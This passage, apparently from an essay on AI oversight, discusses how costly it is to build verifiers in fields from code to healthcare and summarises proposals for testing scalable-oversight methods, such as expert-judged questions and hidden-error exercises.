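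Building verifiers is slow and expensive. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes what verification requires in different fields. Checking programs requires an environment to run them in, and checking engineering designs requires costly solvers or slow simulators. In healthcare, a verifier must check the model's whole sequence of actions, including their safety, which takes human reviewers or an elaborate system of model judges. Even in mathematics, software that compares final answers can fail when two correct answers are written differently.

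Building better verifiers is the option with the best long-term prospects, because a better verifier can also help the overseer, so that cautious training gives up less capability. But a developer may spend years on a verifier for research judgement that never becomes reliable, while models keep improving in the domains that are already easy to check.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test progress. The first uses questions that only experts can judge, and checks whether a new oversight method brings non-experts closer to the experts' answers. The second uses research projects completed after a model's training data ends, so researchers know the outcomes but the model hasn't been trained on them. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help.

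For vetted reintroduction, such tests should include good work that looked wrong at first. If a verifier improves only at rejecting bad research plans, the recovery fraction for research judgement will barely increase.
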